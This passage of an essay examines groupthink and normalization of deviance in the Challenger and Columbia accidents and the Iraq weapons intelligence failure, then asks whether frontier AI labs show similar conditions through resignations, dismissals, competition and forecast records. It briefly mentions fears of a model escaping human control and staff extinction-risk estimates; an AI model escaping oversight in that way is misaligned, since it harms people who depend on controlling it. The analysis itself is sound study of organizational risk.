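The argument against groupthink is that the dissenters spoke at length and the managers understood them. The call also included engineers and managers from both a contractor and its customer, so the participants were not one close-knit group. Thiokol's managers changed their advice after learning what the customer wanted to hear, much as the employees in Prendergast's model adjust their reports toward the boss's opinion. But Mason testified that Hardy's remark made little difference to him.

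The warning also did not reach the people who made the final decision. After an earlier call that evening, Judson Lovingood, an official at Marshall, had suggested alerting the shuttle program's manager. Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle office, confirmed to the commission that he had decided not to. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the senior officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

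Neither side made good use of the evidence it had. The commission's report compared all the earlier flights, including those without damage. Heat had damaged O-rings on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. The people on the call had mainly compared the damaged flights with one another, which made the leak at 75°F look like strong evidence that temperature did not matter. A friendlier or more open meeting would not have corrected that mistake unless someone had thought to include the undamaged flights.

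### One in a hundred, or one in a hundred thousand

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one. A safety officer who studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25.

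Previous success was weak evidence for the managers' estimate that the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100,000 per flight. Challenger was flying the 25th shuttle mission. If the risk was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance that all 24 earlier missions would succeed was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost 100%. Those successes were therefore only about 1.27 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers'. The loss of Challenger was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate. This assumes that every flight carried the same risk, and the cold morning of the launch was probably more dangerous than average. But NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, about 1 in 68, which is much closer to the engineers' estimate.

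Feynman could not tell whether management believed its figure or used it to persuade outsiders. The evidence that NASA overestimated the shuttle's reliability is strong, but engineers were not always more realistic than managers. Engineers at the company that made the shuttle's main engines put the chance of an engine causing a mission to fail at 1 in 10,000, while Marshall's engineers put it at 1 in 300.

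### How a defect became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the error originated in the years before the call, as NASA's technical experts repeatedly redefined departures from expected performance as acceptable. She called this the normalization of deviance. The designers had not intended hot gas to damage the O-rings. When it first did, engineers concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage, and the next review started from that conclusion. Engineers then saw similar damage as normal and somewhat worse damage as a small change.

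As an example of this reasoning, Feynman describes how officials claimed a safety factor of three because gas had eroded an O-ring to only a third of the depth at which one had failed in a test. He compared this to finding a crack a third of the way through a bridge beam and declaring the bridge three times as strong as it needed to be. An AI lab could make the same mistake if it designed a safeguard to stop every dangerous request, found that one in a thousand got through without causing harm, and then worried only if the rate rose to two in a thousand.

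Communication failures helped the accepted view persist. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes what Vaughan called "structural secrecy", the lack of communication between levels of the agency. The Rogers Commission found that a manager at Marshall had imposed a formal launch restriction because of the joint and then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last. The senior officials who reviewed that flight had not heard of the restriction or the waivers.

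Unlike groupthink, normalization of deviance does not require a cohesive group, a crisis or a silenced critic. Each decision can follow the rules and look reasonable beside the previous one. Vaughan's account explains why managers on the call demanded so much proof of a danger they had officially accepted. It does less to explain why Thiokol's managers reversed their own engineers' advice within half an hour. Hardy's reaction and the wish to satisfy an important customer may explain the reversal.

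On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam from its fuel tank had hit its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a history much like Challenger's. The original design did not permit foam strikes, but NASA had come to treat them as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, an unusually large piece of foam had damaged a booster. Managers gave the problem a lower priority than earlier, similar foam losses and postponed the deadline for fixing it until after Columbia's flight.

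Most of NASA's leaders changed in the 17 years between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, but the agency still had tight budgets, ambitious schedules and weak safety oversight. That is evidence against blaming one close-knit group of leaders. However, the Columbia investigation board found no record of mounting alarm about foam comparable to the warnings Thiokol's engineers had left about Challenger's O-rings. Encouraging dissent would not have been enough before Columbia, because few people at NASA had noticed the danger and the agency needed people to look for it.

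The board disagreed with Feynman's comparison of the launches to Russian roulette. Someone playing Russian roulette knows he may die, whereas NASA's staff thought they had good reasons to consider each flight safe. Vaughan wrote most of the chapter comparing the two accidents, so the board's report does not independently confirm her theory.

### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. After the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program.

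The agencies had some contrary evidence. Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes, which the CIA took to be parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely meant for artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Reports of mobile biological weapons laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi exile known as Curveball. German intelligence handled him, and American officers could barely question him. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles before the war.

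In its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence blamed a "group think" dynamic for the Iraq weapons error. It concluded that analysts, their managers and the people collecting intelligence all presumed that Iraq had active weapons programs, so they treated ambiguous evidence as conclusive and played down contrary evidence. They also failed to use the agencies' formal procedures for challenging assumptions, such as having a team argue the opposite case.

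A presidential commission on weapons of mass destruction reported in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed those judgments, but acknowledged that the atmosphere had not encouraged scepticism. Serious doubts about Curveball had not reached policymakers. The commission also concluded that analysts had in effect required proof that Iraq did not have weapons. Thiokol's managers had similarly sought proof that the boosters would fail.

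The official inquiries nevertheless describe something different from Janis's theory. In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2006) pointed out that Janis wrote about small, close-knit groups, whereas the Iraq analysts worked across several large agencies. They were not unanimous, since the October estimate included the objections from the State Department and the Department of Energy. Foreign intelligence services, including those of countries that opposed the war, also believed Iraq had banned weapons. This is less decisive evidence against groupthink because the services shared some of their information and could have been misled by the same errors.

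Jervis thought it had been reasonable to infer that Saddam Hussein was hiding something. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had hidden weapons programs from inspectors before, and had endured years of economic sanctions when full cooperation might have ended them. But analysts were too certain and failed to make clear how much of their case rested on this inference rather than on direct evidence. They also gave too little thought to other explanations of his behaviour, such as a wish to make Iran believe he still had the weapons. Jervis argued that with better analysis, they would probably have reached the same conclusion, but with less confidence.

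A simple calculation shows how an untested assumption can cause overprecision. Suppose analysts begin by thinking it 80% likely that Iraq has hidden weapons. They also think that a thorough search would miss such weapons half the time. After a search finds nothing, the probability should be:

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 67%

After three independent searches that find nothing, the analysts' estimate of the probability that Iraq has the weapons should be 33%. But if they assume that Iraq could hide the weapons from any search, an empty search is not evidence either way, and they will stay at 80%. If they treat the empty searches as proof of clever concealment, they may become even more confident that the weapons exist. Analysts can reason this way without liking one another or fearing the group's disapproval, though working among people who share the assumption makes it less likely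 that anyone will test it.

The Iraq error also affected later judgments. In 2011, President Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Estimates ranged from 30 or 40% (from teams assigned to be sceptical) to 95% (from the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit). According to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), Michael Morell of the CIA said 60% and told Obama that he had lowered his estimate somewhat because he remembered the mistake about Iraq. Bin Laden was there, and although Morell's caution may still have been right, an organization can overcorrect after an embarrassing mistake. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, notes that some scholars consider national security officials more prone to underconfidence than to overconfidence, and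 that it is hard to tell which is more common.

### Choosing cases because they failed

A single outcome rarely shows whether a forecast was sound. NASA's claim of 1 in 100,000 was an exception, because it was so extreme that one accident was strong evidence against it. The Joint Chiefs' three in ten and Morell's 60% were moderate enough that neither outcome would have been strong evidence against them.

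Researchers who study only failures can also mistake a common feature of decisions for a cause of failure. Suppose groups make 100 important decisions, members agree easily in 80 of them, and a fifth of decisions fail whether or not members agreed easily. Easy agreement will then precede 16 of the 20 failures, and someone who studies only those 20 may conclude that it is dangerous. But it will also precede 64 of the 80 successes, which is the same proportion.

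Janis did include two successes, the missile crisis and the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe after the Second World War. But he chose them knowing how they had turned out, and two are too few to show how often good decisions have the same symptoms. Esser describes a 1979 study in which Philip Tetlock avoided part of this problem by coding what leaders had said publicly at the time. In Janis's groupthink cases, leaders had spoken about the issues in simpler terms and praised their own side more than in the successes. The theory also predicts that they would be harsher about their opponents, but they were not. But speeches made to win public support are a poor guide to what people said in private meetings.

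Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow used a better design in *Groupthink versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations* (2010), comparing 39 foreign policy decisions by nine administrations, including successes as well as failures. The more faults they found in how leaders had organized a group and how its members had handled information, the worse the decision tended to turn out. This result agrees with the earlier study of 19 international crises by Herek, Janis and Huth, and makes it harder to attribute the link between process and results to researchers choosing famous disasters.

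Thirty-nine cases are few for separating so many possible causes, and nobody assigned the groups their procedures at random, so a desperate situation could have caused both a hurried discussion and a bad result. The evidence about each discussion comes largely from histories, so hindsight may have influenced it. Most importantly, a group can consult too few experts or consider too few options for reasons other than a desire for agreement, such as a lack of time or a leader who has already decided for political reasons. The comparison therefore gives stronger support to Janis's advice on how to make decisions than to his claim that the desire for agreement causes bad ones.

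## Do frontier AI labs have the conditions that produce groupthink?

Frontier labs have several of the conditions that Janis and later researchers described, including a shared mission, secret projects, valuable shares and close rivals. But in 2026 their employees disagreed with them far more openly than Janis's theory would predict. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, resignations and leaks, and most of it concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. Much less is public about how people at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI make decisions.

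### Belief, mission and loyalty

The best evidence of selection by belief comes from Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly, and they didn't trust those leaders with such a powerful technology. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good and came to see AI as a neglected danger. By taking the job, these recruits also accepted that a careful company should build the technology they feared.

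Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and people who know the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Its staff are therefore probably less alike than its founders were. But in Van den Steen's model of corporate culture, shared beliefs are strongest among the most important employees, so the people who make the biggest decisions could still think alike.

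Both companies also have a mission that goes beyond profit. Anthropic told Nolan that it wants to start a "race to the top" by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. A mission like this can encourage employees to believe in the group's own morality, which Janis counted as a symptom of groupthink. It also gives them a standard for criticizing their employer. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and complained that products had come before safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026. He wrote in his farewell letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions" (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting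 OpenAI and Anthropic*).

OpenAI's staff showed their loyalty in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Pressure from employees and investors led to his return after five days (Fortune, 2025).

The letter looks like a cohesive group defending its leader, but employees had other reasons to sign. Altman's removal put in doubt a planned sale that would have let them cash out some of their shares. Some may have signed because nearly everyone else had, and a public signature does not reveal what someone privately thinks. The letter is also poor evidence about how OpenAI makes technical decisions. Janis studied small groups that met regularly, and the equivalent at a lab would be the few people who decide when to train or release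 a model. Outsiders know very little about how those people talk to one another.

### Founders, secrecy and shares

The experiments on directive leaders varied whether the leader announced a preferred answer and discouraged others. Altman at OpenAI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic are both prominent co-founders with a public vision of what AI will do, but a founder can have such a vision without directing discussion in this way. Both have also spoken openly about the dangers of AI, which makes it easier for staff to raise them. They may still discourage discussion of what to do about those dangers if they have already announced a plan.

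Secrecy is easier to document. The labs' most capable models are often unreleased, so few outsiders can test what staff believe about them. That insulates staff from informed criticism, but it also means they know things their critics don't. When an employee dismisses an outsider's opinion of an unreleased model, it is hard to tell whether he is closed-minded or better informed.

OpenAI once required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticize the company or disclose confidential information. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, often most of their total pay. The practice dated from 2019 or earlier and became public in May 2024 because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit the month before, refused to sign and told Vox about it. The agreements discouraged informed critics from speaking out even after they no longer had a job to lose, and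 gave current employees a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

OpenAI then dropped the terms and told former employees that it would not enforce them. Fortune (2024) lists eight more departures by August of that year, including the co-founder John Schulman. In September 2026, Tomek Korbak wrote publicly, while working as a researcher at OpenAI, that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be free to say so.

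Shares still tie employees to their company's success. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, though its value later fell closer to $1 trillion. Employees with large holdings have a reason to think well of the company's plans, and owning the same shares gives colleagues the kind of common fate that Bénabou considered dangerous. But large holdings can also free people to leave. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes online commenters who wanted anyone resigning on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they had cashed in. If the commenters are right, the public critics are mostly people who have already made their money, and those who still depend on their shares may be keeping doubts to themselves.

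### Deadlines and rivals

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had helped draft the company's framework for preparing for dangerous capabilities and overseen safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, an average of one every three and a half months over his whole time there.

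In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson described a company sprinting from one launch to the next. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that the company's approach to safety began with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He also thought humility would not come naturally to people who had succeeded through extreme confidence. In WBOI's radio interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that releasing products and then improving them had worked well for chatbots, but he thought systems able to act in the world needed the redundancy of commercial aviation, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash.

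Robinson's account is closer to the collective overoptimism that 't Hart described than to Janis's picture of an anxious group, and it resembles how NASA's managers treated past success as proof of safety. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson felt he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the company's pace made this nearly impossible. He did not mainly complain that colleagues kept quiet. A rushed organization can let people object but leave no time to act on their objections.

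This is one person's judgment, though his job gave him a close view of the safety work. OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had recently cancelled the release of a model it considered unreliable, so it does not always put the launch schedule first.

OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other and with Chinese start-ups that have produced competitive models. Mint reports that Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, warned that people were using an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster. An outside threat is one of Janis's situational pressures. Because these rivals are real, showing that groupthink was involved would require evidence that staff exaggerated how close a rival was and failed to check.

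### What 25 researchers told interviewers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, give a more systematic view of beliefs inside and outside the labs. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers about whether AI would take over AI research. Automating this research could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier labs, four had done so before, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or at non-profits.

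Most of the researchers at frontier labs saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. The academics' views varied more, and several expected major obstacles. The four former lab researchers were divided. Participants also said that colleagues at the same kind of institution tended to think alike.

The people from frontier labs all said they regularly discussed the subject at work, and none described it as taboo. One said that leaders raised their own worries and encouraged staff to think about them, and another said that even colleagues who did not believe in human-level AI joined in. Academics described more pressure to keep quiet. One doctoral student said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being ridiculed as "a bit of a crackpot", and a professor said that people in academia see a lack of criticism as a lack of knowledge. There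 may therefore be pressure to conform on both sides, toward belief in the labs and toward scepticism in universities, so outside academics are a useful but not neutral check on a lab's forecasts.

Participants in Field and colleagues' study offered several explanations for the divide. Some lab researchers said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs, which is the selection effect that Van den Steen modelled. Sceptics pointed out that labs have an incentive to exaggerate because they depend on investors. A former lab researcher emphasized that people inside the labs had watched progress for years and seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong.

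That experience can be a good reason to trust the insiders. Progress in 2026, including mathematical proofs produced by unreleased models, has so far fitted their expectations better than those of the more sceptical academics. But people can also learn from it to ignore the next objection without examining it, which is how Nguyen's echo chambers resist correction. The interviewers asked participants what evidence would change their minds, and milestones or such evidence came up in 22 of the 25 interviews. That is encouraging, although nearly all the examples that Field and colleagues give are signs that automation is approaching, not that it has stalled.

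The sample limits what anyone can conclude from these interviews. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 (14%) took part. They found ten of the 25 through professional contacts, including some from an AI safety training program, or through recommendations from earlier participants. They did ask for people who might disagree, which should have added variety. One person identified the themes in the transcripts, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have found the same ones. The researchers used Claude, Anthropic's own model, to classify participants' positions for the charts.

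Seven people would be too few to generalize from even if they were a random sample. If 35% of lab researchers never discussed the subject at work, the chance that seven randomly chosen researchers would all say they did is 0.65⁷, or about 5%. The unanimous answer is therefore compatible with nearly a third of lab researchers never discussing it. The share could be higher still, because people interested in the subject are more likely to accept an interview about it.

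### Open dissent in 2026

Coxon's resignation produced much more direct evidence about dissent. After three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing toward AI that could improve itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under so much pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also thought researchers saw the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He left Anthropic after only four months, before any of his shares vested, so the commenters' suspicion about cashed-in stock does not apply to his holdings there.

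Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend (alignment), wrote publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to have one. In a group suffering from groupthink, colleagues should have united against Coxon, and such a statement from a senior employee is hard to reconcile with an illusion of invulnerability.

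"It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, adding that it was now public, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. These employees knew that others shared their doubts, so they were not in a state of pluralistic ignorance, but they had been quieter in public. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for regulation, said that people had long been afraid of seeming too alarmist. He has an interest in presenting the outburst as a turning point, but the group chat supports his claim.

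Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published similar warnings under their own names, and some employees urged top executives to pause development. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, so the signers were a minority of the three companies' staff, but there were too many of them for anyone at the labs to believe that everyone agreed.

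Researchers also seem to have changed what companies did. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Employees told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers, and the company supported bills in Illinois and California. Curi attributes this influence to a shortage of top researchers, some of whom have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Employees who are less sought after may be less free to object.

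OpenAI responded that internal debate is good, but that its policy depends on what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing. Curi's sources also said that executives had adapted to a political backlash and wanted to shape rules they now considered inevitable, so the company might have changed course without pressure from staff. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which at least suggests that people outside the company thought the researchers had real influence.

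By late November, the disagreement was about whether to release models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models were safe to release. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Several employees of frontier labs said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

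OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic agreed that keeping a model inside the company did not make the model safe. It said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. If the employees are right about their executives, staff doubts may not influence decisions enough. But executives have clearly heard the general warning, since Altman and Amodei have repeated it.

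All this is strong evidence that frontier labs don't suppress every doubt, but weaker evidence of how common the doubts are. Worried employees have more reason to talk to journalists than contented ones, and two dozen sources are a tiny fraction of the staff. Their opinions are also not independent. Some employees joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed, and several gave the same figure of "more than 10%" for the risk of extinction. Discussion among worried colleagues can make their views more extreme, as it can among optimists.

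Resignations can also make opinion within a lab more uniform without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers think their lab is moving too fast, and half of them leave. If 4 of the other 80 leave for unrelated reasons, the share who hold that view falls from 20% to about 12%. The people who remain will hear fewer objections and may conclude that the concern has faded.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

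On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three researchers. It said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, violating its policies and breaking the trust essential to its work. The company did not name them, but the Wall Street Journal did, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. One was Korbak, who had written three weeks earlier that he was happy to be free to criticize the company. Another had recently posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans.

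The evidence does not establish that the dismissals were retaliation, though the timing makes that a natural suspicion. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Mishandling Of Sensitive Information* cites a BBC report that OpenAI had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Many other employees had publicly criticized the labs in the same weeks. A lab also has good reasons to restrict information that could help someone steal or misuse a model. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, accepted that safety researchers should not be free to disclose any technical secret. But he objected that the company had not said what kind of information was involved, which outsiders would need to know to judge whether dismissal was justified.

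According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Such organizations can provide the informed outside criticism that an insulated group lacks. A rule against unauthorized disclosure may be proper and still increase insulation, especially if the dismissals make other employees afraid to talk to outside experts even when they are allowed to. This could happen whatever OpenAI's motive was.

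### Is one question closed?

Frontier labs could have this much dissent and still have groupthink if employees may say anything about the dangers of AI as long as they accept that "we" should be the ones to build it. Their disagreement about risk would be real, but it would not extend to the decision to build AI, on which the company depends.

Some of the evidence is consistent with groupthink. No current employee named in these reports called for their own company to give up frontier AI while its competitors continued. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger and the lack of a plan, but he stayed at Anthropic and defended its intentions. Coxon, who left the industry, also argued that private companies should not make this decision alone. Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, which would keep it at the frontier. Even the proposal not to release the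 most powerful models would let the labs keep building and using them.

Other evidence fits less well. Some insiders in Mills's report wanted companies to stop training new models, and both companies were debating it. Employees have also asked their executives for a pause. A pause is not the same as giving up the work, but people who can argue for one to their bosses are questioning more than the details of safety testing.

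The absence of employees who want their lab to close is also weak evidence of a taboo, because people with that view may never join or may resign later. Public evidence so far shows that employees widely share the premise that their lab should exist, but not that they enforce it. Showing enforcement would require records of colleagues deflecting people who questioned the premise, or an anonymous survey that found much more doubt than employees express openly.

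Employees who disagree about danger may also share, without noticing it, the assumption that their models will be extremely capable. A researcher who fears a model will escape human control and an executive who hopes to sell it both expect this. Warnings about risk therefore do little to test a lab's forecasts of its own technical progress, and can make those forecasts seem more credible. The interviews by Field and colleagues suggest that disagreement with this assumption was more common outside the labs than inside them.

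### Competition instead of belief

The labs might also continue because none of them can stop the others. Stanciuc describes a trap in which everyone seems to believe the risk is real, but nobody thinks they can stop alone without handing the lead to whoever worries least. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that researchers may think mainly about superintelligence, but the labs also have to raise billions of dollars every year by showing investors that revenue is growing. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the New York Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to pause together.

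This explanation does not require anyone to suppress doubts. Suppose two labs both believe the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both continue, 9% if only one does, and 3% if neither does. Both would prefer that neither continued. But a lab that stops alone loses its income and influence and lowers the risk by only one percentage point, so each may continue even though its staff discuss the danger freely and estimate it accurately.

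Belief becomes important again if each lab thinks that it is the safer one:

| Who continues | Risk of catastrophe, according to lab A | Risk of catastrophe, according to lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs | 10% | 10% |
| Only lab A | 8% | 12% |
| Only lab B | 12% | 8% |
| Neither lab | 3% | 3% |

With these beliefs, each lab thinks that stopping alone would raise the risk from 10% to 12%, so continuing seems like a duty. But they cannot both be the safer lab, so at least one ranks itself too high, and a group that admires its own values might not notice. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they did not trust its leaders with the technology. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. Competition can explain why labs keep going, but the argument that a particular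 lab makes the race safer depends on whether it is safer than its rivals, which its own staff are badly placed to judge.

The evidence on how competition affects safety is also mixed. Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, and worried mainly about what it would do as the pressure grew. Both labs have delayed work at some disadvantage to themselves, so competition does not rule out every pause. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction" and said that if experiments had become unsafe, the labs should shut down. Huang is not neutral, since Nvidia sells most of the chips that the labs use. But he raised an option, shutting down, that a lab preoccupied with its rivals may fail to consider.

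The two explanations predict different responses from a lab that can verify its rivals have slowed down. If competition alone keeps the lab going, it should slow down too. If its people are committed to being the ones who build the technology, they will tend to find new reasons to continue. In September 2026, Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported a slower pace. Their statements fit either explanation, because supporting a slowdown commits a company to little until its rivals accept limits that it can check.

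## Do AI labs in fact overrate their own prospects?

A lab can meet many of the conditions for groupthink and still judge its prospects correctly. Those prospects depend on how fast the technology will advance, whether the lab will lead its rivals and whether its safeguards will hold, and the lab may be right about one of these and badly wrong about another. Lab leaders have made forecasts about the technology with specific dates, and outsiders can check a few of them. There is much less public evidence on how well labs judge their position against rivals or the strength of their safeguards.

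### Forecasts about the technology

In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and said that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, checked the first prediction just over seven months later in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It interpreted the prediction generously, as a claim about Anthropic alone, and counted the code merged into the company's shared codebase. By Redwood's estimate, AI had written about half of that code, and only a minority of teams had reached 90%. The share would have been closer to 90% if Redwood had included every script that someone ran once and discarded. The prediction was further off if it referred to all professional programming.

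Amodei did not clearly admit the miss. He told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and qualified this only when the interviewer followed up, saying that it held on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood found this more worrying than the forecast, because Anthropic's approach to safety depends partly on people trusting what it reports about its models. Other offhand claims exceeded the measured figures. In January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a figure for May of more than 80% of merged code, which is probably a little low because Anthropic cannot trace every line that its model Claude wrote.

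A forecast of no change would have been less accurate than Amodei's. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code. When the share reached about 50%, a forecast that it would stay at 3% would have been wrong by 47 percentage points, while Amodei's was wrong by 40. By May 2026, the 3% forecast would have been wrong by at least 77 points, and a forecast of 100% by less than 20. Amodei foresaw a very large change but expected it too soon. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a technology blog post, concluded that AI might well be writing 90% of all new code by the time it was published, though it offered no data. Its writer had saved the forecast for a year expecting to laugh at it.

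Amodei gave a range of three to six months for his forecast, from which Redwood inferred that he saw about a 65% chance of it coming true within six months. At those odds, one miss is weak evidence of bias. Redwood expected reaching 90% to take between 9 and 15 months. That was closer to the truth, although after 14 months the measured share was known only to be above 80%.

OpenAI has a better claim to have made an accurate forecast. In October 2025, Sam Altman said the company planned to build an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal. It defined a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction,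 including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI both defined the goal and judged whether it had met it. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. That is consistent with working "under human direction", but someone who expects an intern to finish a day's work unaided would call the forecast a miss. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain result. Usage had grown, and by mid-August agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user) were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour in the research organization. OpenAI warned that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as such figures suggest.

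The clearest admission of error comes from Meta. In *Exclusive-Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*, Paul and Rozen report that Mark Zuckerberg told employees at a July 2026 meeting that agents had not accelerated as he had expected over at least the previous four months. In May, Meta had laid off about 10% of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 people to AI teams. Zuckerberg recalled that when executives began planning these changes in January and February, they were "super optimistic" about tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. His senior colleagues had also worried that Meta would adapt too slowly.

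There is no evidence that anyone at Meta held back a doubt, although shared optimism and a fear of falling behind could easily lead a group to talk itself into a mistake. Zuckerberg acknowledged the error within about two months of the layoffs. The restructuring was also meant to help pay for expensive data centres, so a more cautious forecast might not have prevented it. The executives may have misjudged their own company more than the technology. Anthropic reported that by May, Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended programming tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged the results. Zuckerberg now expects more significant benefits within three to six months of the July meeting, or by January 2027 at the latest.

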